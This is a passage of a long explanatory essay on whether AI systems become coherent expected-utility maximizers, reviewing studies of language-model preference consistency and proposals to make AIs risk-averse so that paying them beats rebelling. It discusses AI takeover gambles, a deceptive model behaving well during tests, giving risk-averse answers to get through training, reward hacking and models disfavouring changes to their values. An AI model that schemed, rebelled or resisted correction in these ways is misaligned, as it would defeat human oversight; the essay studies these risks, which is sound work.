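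Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not protect anyone. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull to behave well. A strong internalist accepts that such a person could exist, but says that they aren't making *genuine* moral judgements. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will conclude that it didn't really judge killing to be wrong, which changes how we describe the machine but not what it does.

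Dung also discusses a more serious challenge from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that people learn to respond to the moral and non-moral features of a situation together, and that a machine might be unable to lose one ability without damaging the other. Dung replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. But if training usually produced both together, the orthogonality thesis could be true and most superintelligent machines could still be good. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for a related switch, in which they defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely.

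Dung therefore also looks at how people build AI. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to get very good at maximizing almost any reward function, even one that leads to pointless behaviour, as with the boat that circled to collect points. This suggests that skill and goals can vary independently if the reward function determines the system's goal. Dung thinks it does, in a modest sense of "goal" that describes patterns of behaviour and doesn't imply that the system wants reward. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward function to train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. If only some reward functions would work, the range of goals a superintelligence could have would be narrower.

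## Are language models becoming more rational or less coherent?

Dung had to argue about superintelligent machines that nobody had built. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are easier to study, and since 2023 economists, philosophers and computer scientists have often tested whether their choices and answers are consistent. Two of the best-known results seem to conflict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Hot Mess of AI* that larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings.

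Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if a single ranking of outcomes fits its choices. Hägele and colleagues call a model's errors incoherent if they differ from one attempt to the next. Someone who misspells "receive" the same way every time makes coherent errors by Hägele and colleagues' definition, but may still have preferences that no single ranking fits, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Both results could therefore be correct.

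### From shopping baskets to forced choices

*Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Andrews (2026), describes an early test in which Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, budgets to divide between two goods. The tasks covered risk, time, social preferences and food. Chen and colleagues then checked how closely the choices fit a utility function that rises with the amount of each good.

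Their measure, the critical cost efficiency index, shows how close a shopper's choices come to being consistent. The earlier shopper for apples and bread spent $10 on each of two days, when the other day's basket would have cost $8. These purchases contradict each other only if a $2 saving matters to the shopper. If we ignore savings of up to 20 percent, the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.8. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people in comparable experiments. For a shopper with $10, an index of 0.997 means ignoring savings of only 3 cents.

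However, a shopper choosing between two goods on a limited number of budgets has few opportunities to be inconsistent. Andrews expects richer problems to expose more violations. He also mentions a 2025 experiment in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

Mazeika and colleagues asked about states of the world instead of shopping, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

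They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the bell-curve function that converts any number into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a pet goldfish has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 0.84. The model should then choose the parrot 84 times out of 100.

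These fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three randomly sampled outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires.

The utilities described so far are as-if utilities, but Mazeika and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. A simple formula applied to that activity could predict a model's utilities, and it worked better in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it to choose. They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 percent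 of the time.

Some of the measured values were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this result doesn't show that today's models actively resist changes to their values.

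The forced-choice format can't settle the dispute over completeness, because a nurse with no preference between a hospital job and a ship job would still have to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, and larger models gave the same answer more often when the framing changed. But a nurse who always broke ties the same way would be just as decisive without having a preference.

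### Does a better option win more often?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They asked whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. For example, a model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved version of A over B.

They took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and arranged seven versions of each in a ladder, from least to most worth choosing. A ladder about a forest, for example, might run from a law that discourages logging there to one that bans it and restores the damaged land. They compared every version with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times, which required about 420,000 answers for all 100 ladders.

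A model choosing between a ladder's outcome and an alternative passes if it never chooses the ladder's outcome less often as that outcome improves. Rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass. If the fifth rate were 0.48, the model would fail, because it would choose the fifth version less often than the fourth. On average, the models passed 59.5 percent of the time. The best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 80.1 percent. When the models had to choose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time, so they did recognize the order of the ladder.

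The test is strict because a single small dip is enough to fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 percent chance of a dip, only about 61 percent of sequences would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also ran a more lenient test of whether a version's position on the ladder helped predict choices they had held back, and it did for about 95 percent of ladders. The models therefore have a rough ranking with many small reversals.

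This is compatible with the rarity of cycles in the earlier study. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot in value, while neighbouring versions on a ladder differ only a little. Small errors in comparing values can therefore reverse the order of neighbouring versions, but they will rarely create a cycle among three random outcomes.

The studies disagree more clearly about model size. Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows the share of sequences that passed.

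| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini did better than the larger standard version in both columns, and reasoning helped at every size. However, GLM-4.5, an open model, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent with reasoning on. With reasoning on, models passed 89 percent of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only about 40 percent of the time on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from.

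Results on moral dilemmas were similarly mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of dilemmas that varied in severity and in the order of the options. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's choices in 36 of the 60 cases. No model's choices fitted a ranking on all 12 sets, although GPT-5.2's did on 10. Models applied their ranking decisively in only 8 of the 60 cases, making every choice the same way at least nine times out of ten.

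### Do models that reason obey the axioms?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms separately.

- *Completeness.* The model chose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then chose again with their order reversed. It could answer "Indifferent", but it failed if its answer depended on the order or if it called the options incomparable.
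- *Transitivity.* The model made all three comparisons among three options, such as lying to save a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death.
- *Continuity.* The model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability *p* and $10 otherwise. As *p* rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, it was supposed to switch only once.
- *Independence.* A model that chose $30 over $20 was supposed to keep choosing the $30 option when both options carried the same 33 percent chance of paying $10 instead.

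Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often, across several model families and sizes. But in the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model can then pass by calculating that the gamble averages exactly $20 when *p* is 50 percent and switching there. Passing shows that the model can pursue a goal it was given, which is closer to rationality as effectiveness than to having consistent preferences of its own. The other two tests often left the goal open, so they come closer to the economist's question of whether a model's own preferences are consistent.

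A model's answer can reveal little about what produced it. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether it preferred $20 or $30. The model wrote that it couldn't receive money, went back and forth for several paragraphs, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. An economist who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt that the model prefers more money to less.

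The prompt can also change which utility function fits. When Tak and colleagues told models to act as if they felt an emotion, obedience to the axioms fell only modestly, but models told to show mild fear never gambled. Someone who wants to know what "the model" values therefore has to decide which prompt to use. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for consistency only within that role.

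### Betting against a chatbot

Inconsistent answers can cost money, at least in principle. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps against language models with intransitive preferences, and Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) against models whose probabilities were inconsistent. Chadwick and colleagues also found ways to repair inconsistent answers after a model has given them.

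Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how large the guaranteed loss could be. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely various returns were on the next day, with each question in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either of those ranges. The first two numbers add up to only 0.7833. A trader could buy a third of a unit of each separate bet and sell a third of a unit of the combined one. The payouts would cancel out whatever the stock did, and the trader would keep

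(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

for each unit staked in total. Nobody traded with the models, so this is a measure of inconsistency rather than real profit.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less consistent, and a remark that someone's gut feeling was 70 percent had one of the largest effects. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about a stock together, the inconsistency almost disappeared, so the model could give consistent probabilities but usually didn't when asked one question at a time.

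Andrews proposes using tests like these to train models. Developers would generate artificial choice problems and train a model on them to reduce a penalty for inconsistency. The penalty could be the guaranteed profit from betting against the model, or one minus its cost efficiency index. A third penalty, for investments whose payoff depends on uncertain events, is zero exactly when one set of probabilities and one risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function can explain every choice.

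These tests are attractive because they don't require anyone to know the right answers. Each test relies on a representation theorem, so a model whose answers meet the theorem's conditions has passed every possible test of that kind of rationality on those answers, though it might still fail on new ones.

Andrews warns that coherence doesn't make a model's objectives good. The penalties don't restrict what it values, so a model that consistently ranked paperclips above people could have a penalty of zero. The standard axioms may also be too strict, because they rule out preferring known odds to unknown ones, a preference some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty.

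This proposal leads more directly to the second step of the argument for AI risk than money pumps do. If developers train models to satisfy the axioms because consistent models are more useful, those models may come to behave like expected-utility maximizers even if nobody would have exploited inconsistent ones.

### What the "hot mess" experiments measured

GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were inconsistent with one another, but they weren't random. When Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times, 95 percent of answers were identical all five times. Hägele and colleagues studied variation between repeated answers to the same question, which was almost absent in Andrews and Sarkar's test.

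They tested reasoning models that were current in summer 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers to every question. They then split the error into two parts:

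error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its separate answers scatter around that average. The share of error that comes from variance is

error-incoherence = variance / error,

with both quantities added up over all the questions first. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that none of its error is consistent. Two invented models show how this works.

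| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 |

Model B has four times the error-incoherence of Model A but a fifth of its total error. Its answers also vary slightly less than Model A's. Its error-incoherence is higher because its bias is much smaller.

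The score can therefore rise just because a model becomes more accurate. In one version of their analysis, Hägele and colleagues measured error by squared distance. By that measure, a model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a squared bias of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random has a squared bias of about 0.013 and a variance of about 0.187, so its error-incoherence is 0.93.

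The clearest experimental result was that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. One possible explanation is that models reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, though both halves were about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered errors, because a long chain of reasoning may just make more of the wrong options look plausible.

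Reasoning made models more consistent in the economists' tests, which mostly compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Here, longer reasoning went with less consistency, but this result compares answers that happened to be long with answers that happened to be short. Models may reason for longer when a question is hard, so the result doesn't show that longer reasoning makes them less consistent. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

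The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving there reliably.

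### A dispute about the word "incoherent"

The paper grew out of a survey that one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, ran in 2023. One group of researchers ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence.

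Part of the reason may be that the survey described coherence in several ways: whether an entity seems to optimize a single fixed utility function, whether its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and whether it avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on all three. A company with dozens of unrelated projects does badly on the first, but it may run every project efficiently without the projects interfering with one another.

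The forum user RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper and its accompanying blog post equivocated. They defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, but drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever goes wrong, but it is extremely incoherent by the paper's measure because almost all of its error comes from variance. Its high incoherence score should not reassure anyone who fears that it will pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent by the same measure.

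Another objection in the discussion of RobertM's critique was that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player, for example, varies its moves unpredictably. The objection doesn't apply to the paper's multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer, but anyone using the measure in games or negotiations would need to allow for it.

In a reply, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism and said the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The author suggested that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the paper hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

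The authors then revised both texts. In the abstract, they now write that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate "error-incoherence", rather than "incoherence". In the blog post, they replaced "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", which is much closer to what the experiments measured. But in the revised abstract they still call larger models "more incoherent" in several settings, and still predict a future in which AI sometimes causes industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

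RobertM's charge of equivocation was therefore largely right about the original wording, and the authors accepted much of it. If we apply Chalmers's method and drop the words "coherent" and "incoherent", the main finding is that these models' wrong answers varied more between attempts when tasks were long or difficult. RobertM accepted that the paper could honestly have reported a result about task length. The remaining dispute is whether we can use such findings to predict how systems much more capable than these will fail.

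A commenter on the critique argued that if models became very good at pursuing goals before they acquired the right ones, their failures should be consistent, because a skilled system with a wrong goal keeps pursuing the same wrong outcome. The commenter took the valley experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target first. RobertM answered that a deceptive system would behave well during the tests and make only innocent, scattered mistakes. Its low bias would then be weak evidence of what it would do later. They disagree about what training produces, so choosing better words won't resolve the dispute.

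The valley experiment is also weak evidence about goals. The small models had only one target to learn, and the training data showed them how to reach it. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a model would learn a different target, as an AI with a harmful goal would have done.

### Staying on task

People also call an AI coherent if it can work on a long project without losing track of what it is doing. Another commenter doubted that more capable agents are getting less coherent, because AI companies are competing to build models that can work for longer.

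METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this kind of ability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has found that time horizons on its tasks, mostly software tasks, double over a matter of months. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

A model can't finish long tasks if it often makes mistakes that it fails to notice. Suppose a single uncorrected mistake ruins a 1,000-step project. To succeed half the time, the model can make only about one such mistake in every 1,400 steps. Its error-incoherence could still be high, because that measure describes only the remaining failures. If a model fails half of its long projects, and fails at a different step each time, its time horizon may be long while nearly all of its error comes from variance.

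An assistant that books business trips might choose a morning flight over an afternoon one, an afternoon flight over an evening one, and an evening flight over a morning one, which is a fault in its preferences. It might book the wrong airport once in fifty trips, and a different wrong airport each time, which gives it high error-incoherence. It might book every flight correctly but forget the hotel on trips with more than six stops. A developer could fix any one of these problems without fixing the other two.

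Long time horizons are evidence against the idea that capable models can't stay organized for long enough to carry out a plan. They are weaker evidence about whether the plan is the model's own, since METR's tasks come with instructions. The models in the "hot mess" experiments date from summer 2025, so their errors may poorly predict the errors of newer models that can handle much longer tasks.

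Hägele and colleagues expect one kind of consistent failure to remain. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between those rewards and what its developers wanted. They think the rewards in their experiments were about right, but worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will make up most of the error as more capable models eliminate the rest. For example, a more capable version of the boat that learned to circle for points instead of racing would collect those points more reliably.

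## Would a risk-averse AI avoid dangerous gambles?

A language model could pass every consistency test in the last section, including those Andrews proposes, whether it avoids risks or is willing to stake everything it has on a coin toss. This difference matters a great deal for AI risk because an AI that tries to take over the world is gambling, and if it failed, people would probably shut it down. Several researchers have therefore proposed making AI systems risk-averse, but "risk-averse" has at least four meanings, and they don't all lead to the same behaviour.

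### Four meanings and one choice

Suppose an AI can either keep 4 percent of the world's resources for sure or try to take all of them, succeeding with probability *p* and ending up with nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to its resources, the 4 percent has a utility of 0.04 and the attempt has an expected utility of *p*, so the AI makes the attempt whenever *p* is above 0.04. Such an AI is risk-neutral in resources, because only the average amount matters to it.

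In economics, risk aversion is a matter of curvature, as in the earlier example of square-root utility. With that function, 4 percent of resources has a utility of 0.2, so the AI makes the attempt only if *p* is above 0.2. The usual measure of curvature, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, is

*A*(*w*) = −*u*″(*w*) / *u*′(*w*),

where *w* is wealth, *u*′ is the slope of the utility function and *u*″ is the rate at which that slope changes. For a straight line, *A* is 0. For the square root it is 1/(2*w*), which shrinks as the agent gets richer.

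The philosopher Lara Buchak locates risk aversion somewhere else. In her theory, which Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarizes, an agent has utilities, probabilities and also a risk function *r*, which determines how much weight the better outcomes get. A gamble with two outcomes has the value

*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)],

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is just expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50 percent chance of an improvement counts for only 0.25. An AI with this risk function and linear utility compares *p*² with 0.04, so it too makes the attempt only if *p* is above 0.2.

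Machine-learning researchers often measure risk by the worst outcomes. One common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst 10 percent of outcomes, or some other fixed share. If the attempt fails at least 10 percent of the time, its worst tenth is all failures and scores 0. When *p* is above 0.9, the score is (*p* − 0.9)/0.1, which exceeds 0.04 only if *p* is above 0.904.

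| AI | Value of keeping 4% | Value of the attempt | Makes the attempt if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 0.04 | *p* | 0.04 |
| Square-root utility | 0.2 | *p* | 0.2 |
| Linear utility, Buchak's weights with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 0.04 | *p*² | 0.2 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.04 | 0, or (*p* − 0.9)/0.1 once *p* passes 0.9 | 0.904 |

The fourth meaning is ordinary caution. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) says that risk-averse people, in the everyday sense, are disinclined to do things that might well lead to a loss or whose benefits aren't guaranteed. This meaning gives no threshold for *p* until somebody decides what counts as a loss, and to whom. A manager who calls an assistant program cautious probably means that it asks before deleting files. The other three meanings concern only risks to whatever the AI itself values, so an AI could be extremely risk-averse in any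 of those senses and still be reckless with other people's files.

### Same choices, different reasons

The AI with square-root utility and the AI with Buchak's weights behave identically in this example and in every other choice between gambles that offer a single prize or nothing, because *w* × *p*² is the square of √*w* × *p*. Their reasons differ. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something.

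We can tell the two AIs apart by offering them a more complicated gamble. Suppose *p* is 0.21, so that both would rather make the attempt than keep the 4 percent. Now let a coin decide whether the AI makes the attempt or keeps the 4 percent. For the square-root AI, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.205, which is still better than 0.2. The other AI has a 60.5 percent chance of ending up with at least 4 percent, and a 10.5 percent chance of ending up with everything. It values the coin toss at

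0.605² × 0.04 + 0.105² × 0.96 ≈ 0.025,

which is worse than 0.04. It prefers the attempt to the 4 percent, but prefers the 4 percent to a coin toss between the two. This breaks the independence axiom, so only the square-root AI maximizes expected utility.

Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are rational. Buchak thinks they are, because two people with the same values and beliefs may reasonably differ over how much a guarantee is worth. *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that someone who is indifferent between two options should be just as happy to let chance pick one, which Buchak's theory doesn't require.

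*What is Risk Aversion?* argues that the standard approach in economics equivocates by giving the same name to Alice's reason and Bob's. In an example it takes from the philosopher Bengt Hansson, a professional gambler refuses to swap a book he is fond of for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler calls this nonsense, because he has trained himself to be neutral about risk and just has no use for a second copy. Some economists answer that utility functions are only meant to describe choices, so the reasons don't matter. That is harmless as a definition, but predicting an AI's next choice requires knowing which reason is at work, because the two AIs in the coin-toss case choose differently as soon as the gamble changes.

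By the same distinction, expected-utility maximizers are risk-neutral in *utility* by construction. They value a sure utility of 0.2 exactly as much as a 20 percent chance of a utility of 1. Buchak's theory allows aversion even to risk in utility. In one of her examples, a start-up job has an expected utility of 4.01 and a stable job has a utility of 4. Any expected-utility maximizer joins the start-up, but someone with the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*² values it at 3.10 and takes the stable job.

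But expected-utility maximizers are risk-neutral in money, resources or paperclips only if their utility is linear in those things, as Naudé (2023) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*. The point goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 discussed a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. A player with square-root utility would pay less than $6.

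### Paying an AI not to rebel

In 2011 the researcher Anna Salamon presented *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, joint work with Carl Shulman on using risk aversion to make AI safer. The work describes an AI that has an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape, and a 20 percent chance of getting caught and shut down. If it cooperates, people will give it a modest reward. The AI maximizes expected utility and values the universe more than the reward, but it may still cooperate because the reward is more certain.

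Whether an AI prefers a safe option to a gamble depends on how soon extra resources stop helping it achieve its goal. Suppose it wants as many copies of some genome as possible, up to a limit *n*. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make *n* copies, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10 percent chance of getting the whole universe. If *n* copies would fill the universe, it prefers the gamble. If *n* is far larger than that, Salamon suggests, the AI might base its choices on the tiny chance that strange physics gives access to vastly more resources. It may then be fairly risk-averse, because having twice as much of the universe doesn't make it twice as good at physics experiments.

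Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, makes the stronger claim that very different utility functions all lead to risk aversion in resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. If so, developers could get risk aversion with almost no extra effort. But training might still often produce one of the exceptions, and "make as much of this as you can" is a simple goal.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, propose training for risk aversion deliberately. Elliott Thornley is the philosopher who argued that there are no coherence theorems. The two recommend a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion,

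*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*),

for which the Arrow–Pratt measure is α at every level of wealth. Their main example sets α at 0.01 per dollar. An AI with this function would choose $40 over a coin toss between $100 and nothing, but it would take the coin toss if the amounts were $4 and $10. Its utility can never exceed 1, so once it has about a thousand dollars, further wealth is worth almost nothing to it.

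Suppose this AI has a 50 percent chance of rebelling successfully, and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay it as promised if it cooperates. Even the whole universe has a utility of at most 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. A promised payment of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)), which passes 0.5 when *x* is about 394. Spread over the future at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

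The low price depends more on the ceiling on utility than on risk aversion itself. On the same terms, an AI with linear utility would want 98 percent of everything, and an AI with square-root utility would want 96 percent. Both would be far too expensive to buy off, even though an economist would call the second one risk-averse. If α were ten thousand times smaller (0.000001), the price would be about $3.94 million, which could still be an affordable payment to a powerful AI that does valuable work.

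If the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no offer will work. Thornley and MacAskill therefore expect the method to fail for extremely powerful AIs but to be useful for the weaker ones that come before them. They build on 2025 proposals by Julian Stastny and colleagues and by Lukas Finnveden for making deals with such AIs, which people could pay to reveal their real goals or do safety research. Salamon saw the same limits in 2011, and called the idea an extra safety measure that nobody should rely on.

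An AI that prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe seems absurd, and the economist Matthew Rabin used similar absurdities to argue against the standard theory of risk aversion. He proved that if someone who maximizes expected utility always refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich they are, they must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount at all, which real people don't do. The AI with α = 0.01 is even more extreme, since it refuses any coin toss in which it could lose $70, whatever the prize. Rabin's result is evidence that the curvature of a utility function doesn't explain people's risk aversion, but the engineers want the AI to be this cautious.

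Thornley and MacAskill also think such an AI would have little reason to abandon its preferences. It satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on it, whereas an AI with Buchak's weights violates one of the axioms. Many risk-averse agents would refuse a single bet but accept a thousand independent repetitions of it, because wins and losses average out. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion would refuse the repetitions too. It refuses a bet with random payoff *X* when the average of *e*^(−α*X*) is above 1, and for independent bets these averages multiply, giving a product that is also above 1. This matters because thousands of copies of a model may face the same choice at once.

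It is less clear that training can produce the right preferences. Developers could offer an AI real choices between small gambles and reward the choice that fits the target function, but they can't train it on real chances to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk when the stakes were low. Thornley (also an author of that study) and MacAskill report that this risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. That is encouraging, but the model only answered questions about enormous gambles and was never offered a real one. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also give risk-averse answers just to get through training.

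None of this would make an AI cautious in the everyday sense. Thornley and MacAskill point out that most traders dislike risking their own wealth, but hedge funds pay them in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. They suggest paying AIs in a similar way, so that risk aversion wouldn't make the AIs less useful. An AI paid this way would gamble with its owner's savings because its pay made that worthwhile.

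### When risk aversion favours taking power

In the original example, the AI could keep 4 percent of resources if it did nothing. If people are instead certain to shut it down, leaving it with nothing, the AIs with linear utility, square-root utility and Buchak's weights all attempt a takeover at any probability of success above zero. The AI that considers only its worst 10 percent of outcomes scores both options 0 until *p* passes 0.9, so it is indifferent up to that point and rebels above it. Curvature can't make a worthless safe option attractive, which is why the proposals all involve giving the AI something it would lose by rebelling.

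In other cases, risk aversion makes things worse. Suppose people promise an AI 10 percent of resources, and it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will keep the promise. It could instead seize 4 percent with certainty. The risk-neutral AI cooperates, because cooperating yields 5 percent on average. All three risk-averse AIs seize the 4 percent.

| AI | Value of the promise | Value of seizing 4% |
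|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Square-root utility | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Linear utility, Buchak's weights with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0 | 0.04 |

For this reason, Thornley and MacAskill limit how risk-averse they want AIs to be. Their AI with α = 0.01 would choose a 51 percent chance of receiving $394 over a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. A more risk-averse AI, with α = 0.1, would choose to steal.

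A modest goal doesn't remove the problem, as Bostrom illustrates with an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. If controlling the factory raises its confidence of success from 99 to 99.9 percent, it has a reason to take control. Power would give it more certainty, which risk-averse agents value highly.

An AI may also want to prevent some things. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paperclips, hates red ones, and faces a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which 2,000 red paperclips appear. A successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe, so rebelling with a 50 percent chance of success cuts the danger to 10 percent. With α = 0.01, the AI cares about that danger enormously, but Thornley and MacAskill calculate that it would still cooperate for $394. If the payment arrives, the AI can make 394 blue paperclips, which makes the catastrophe about 50 times less bad by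 its own measure. If it cooperates, there is a 49 percent chance that the payment doesn't arrive, so the chance of a catastrophe without payment is 0.2 × 0.49, or 9.8 percent. That is slightly less than the 10 percent chance of catastrophe it would face by rebelling.

This calculation assumes that people are just as likely to pay if the catastrophe happens as if it doesn't. That may be reasonable for paperclips, but if the AI fears a war or the collapse of society, the catastrophe itself might stop people from paying. If the AI expected no payment in that case, it would face a 20 percent chance of catastrophe without payment if it cooperated and a 10 percent chance if it rebelled, so it would rebel.

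Thornley and MacAskill's most alarming case is a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare. It might try to drive humanity extinct, because that would rule out even a tiny chance of a future worse than extinction. They conclude that developers shouldn't combine their kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare, and that this risk aversion better suits an AI that follows instructions within fixed limits. So their argument works once "risk-averse" is defined precisely, but only if the AI has something to lose, trusts people to pay, and has a goal for which a small payment helps even when things go badly.

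### How much extinction risk should people accept?

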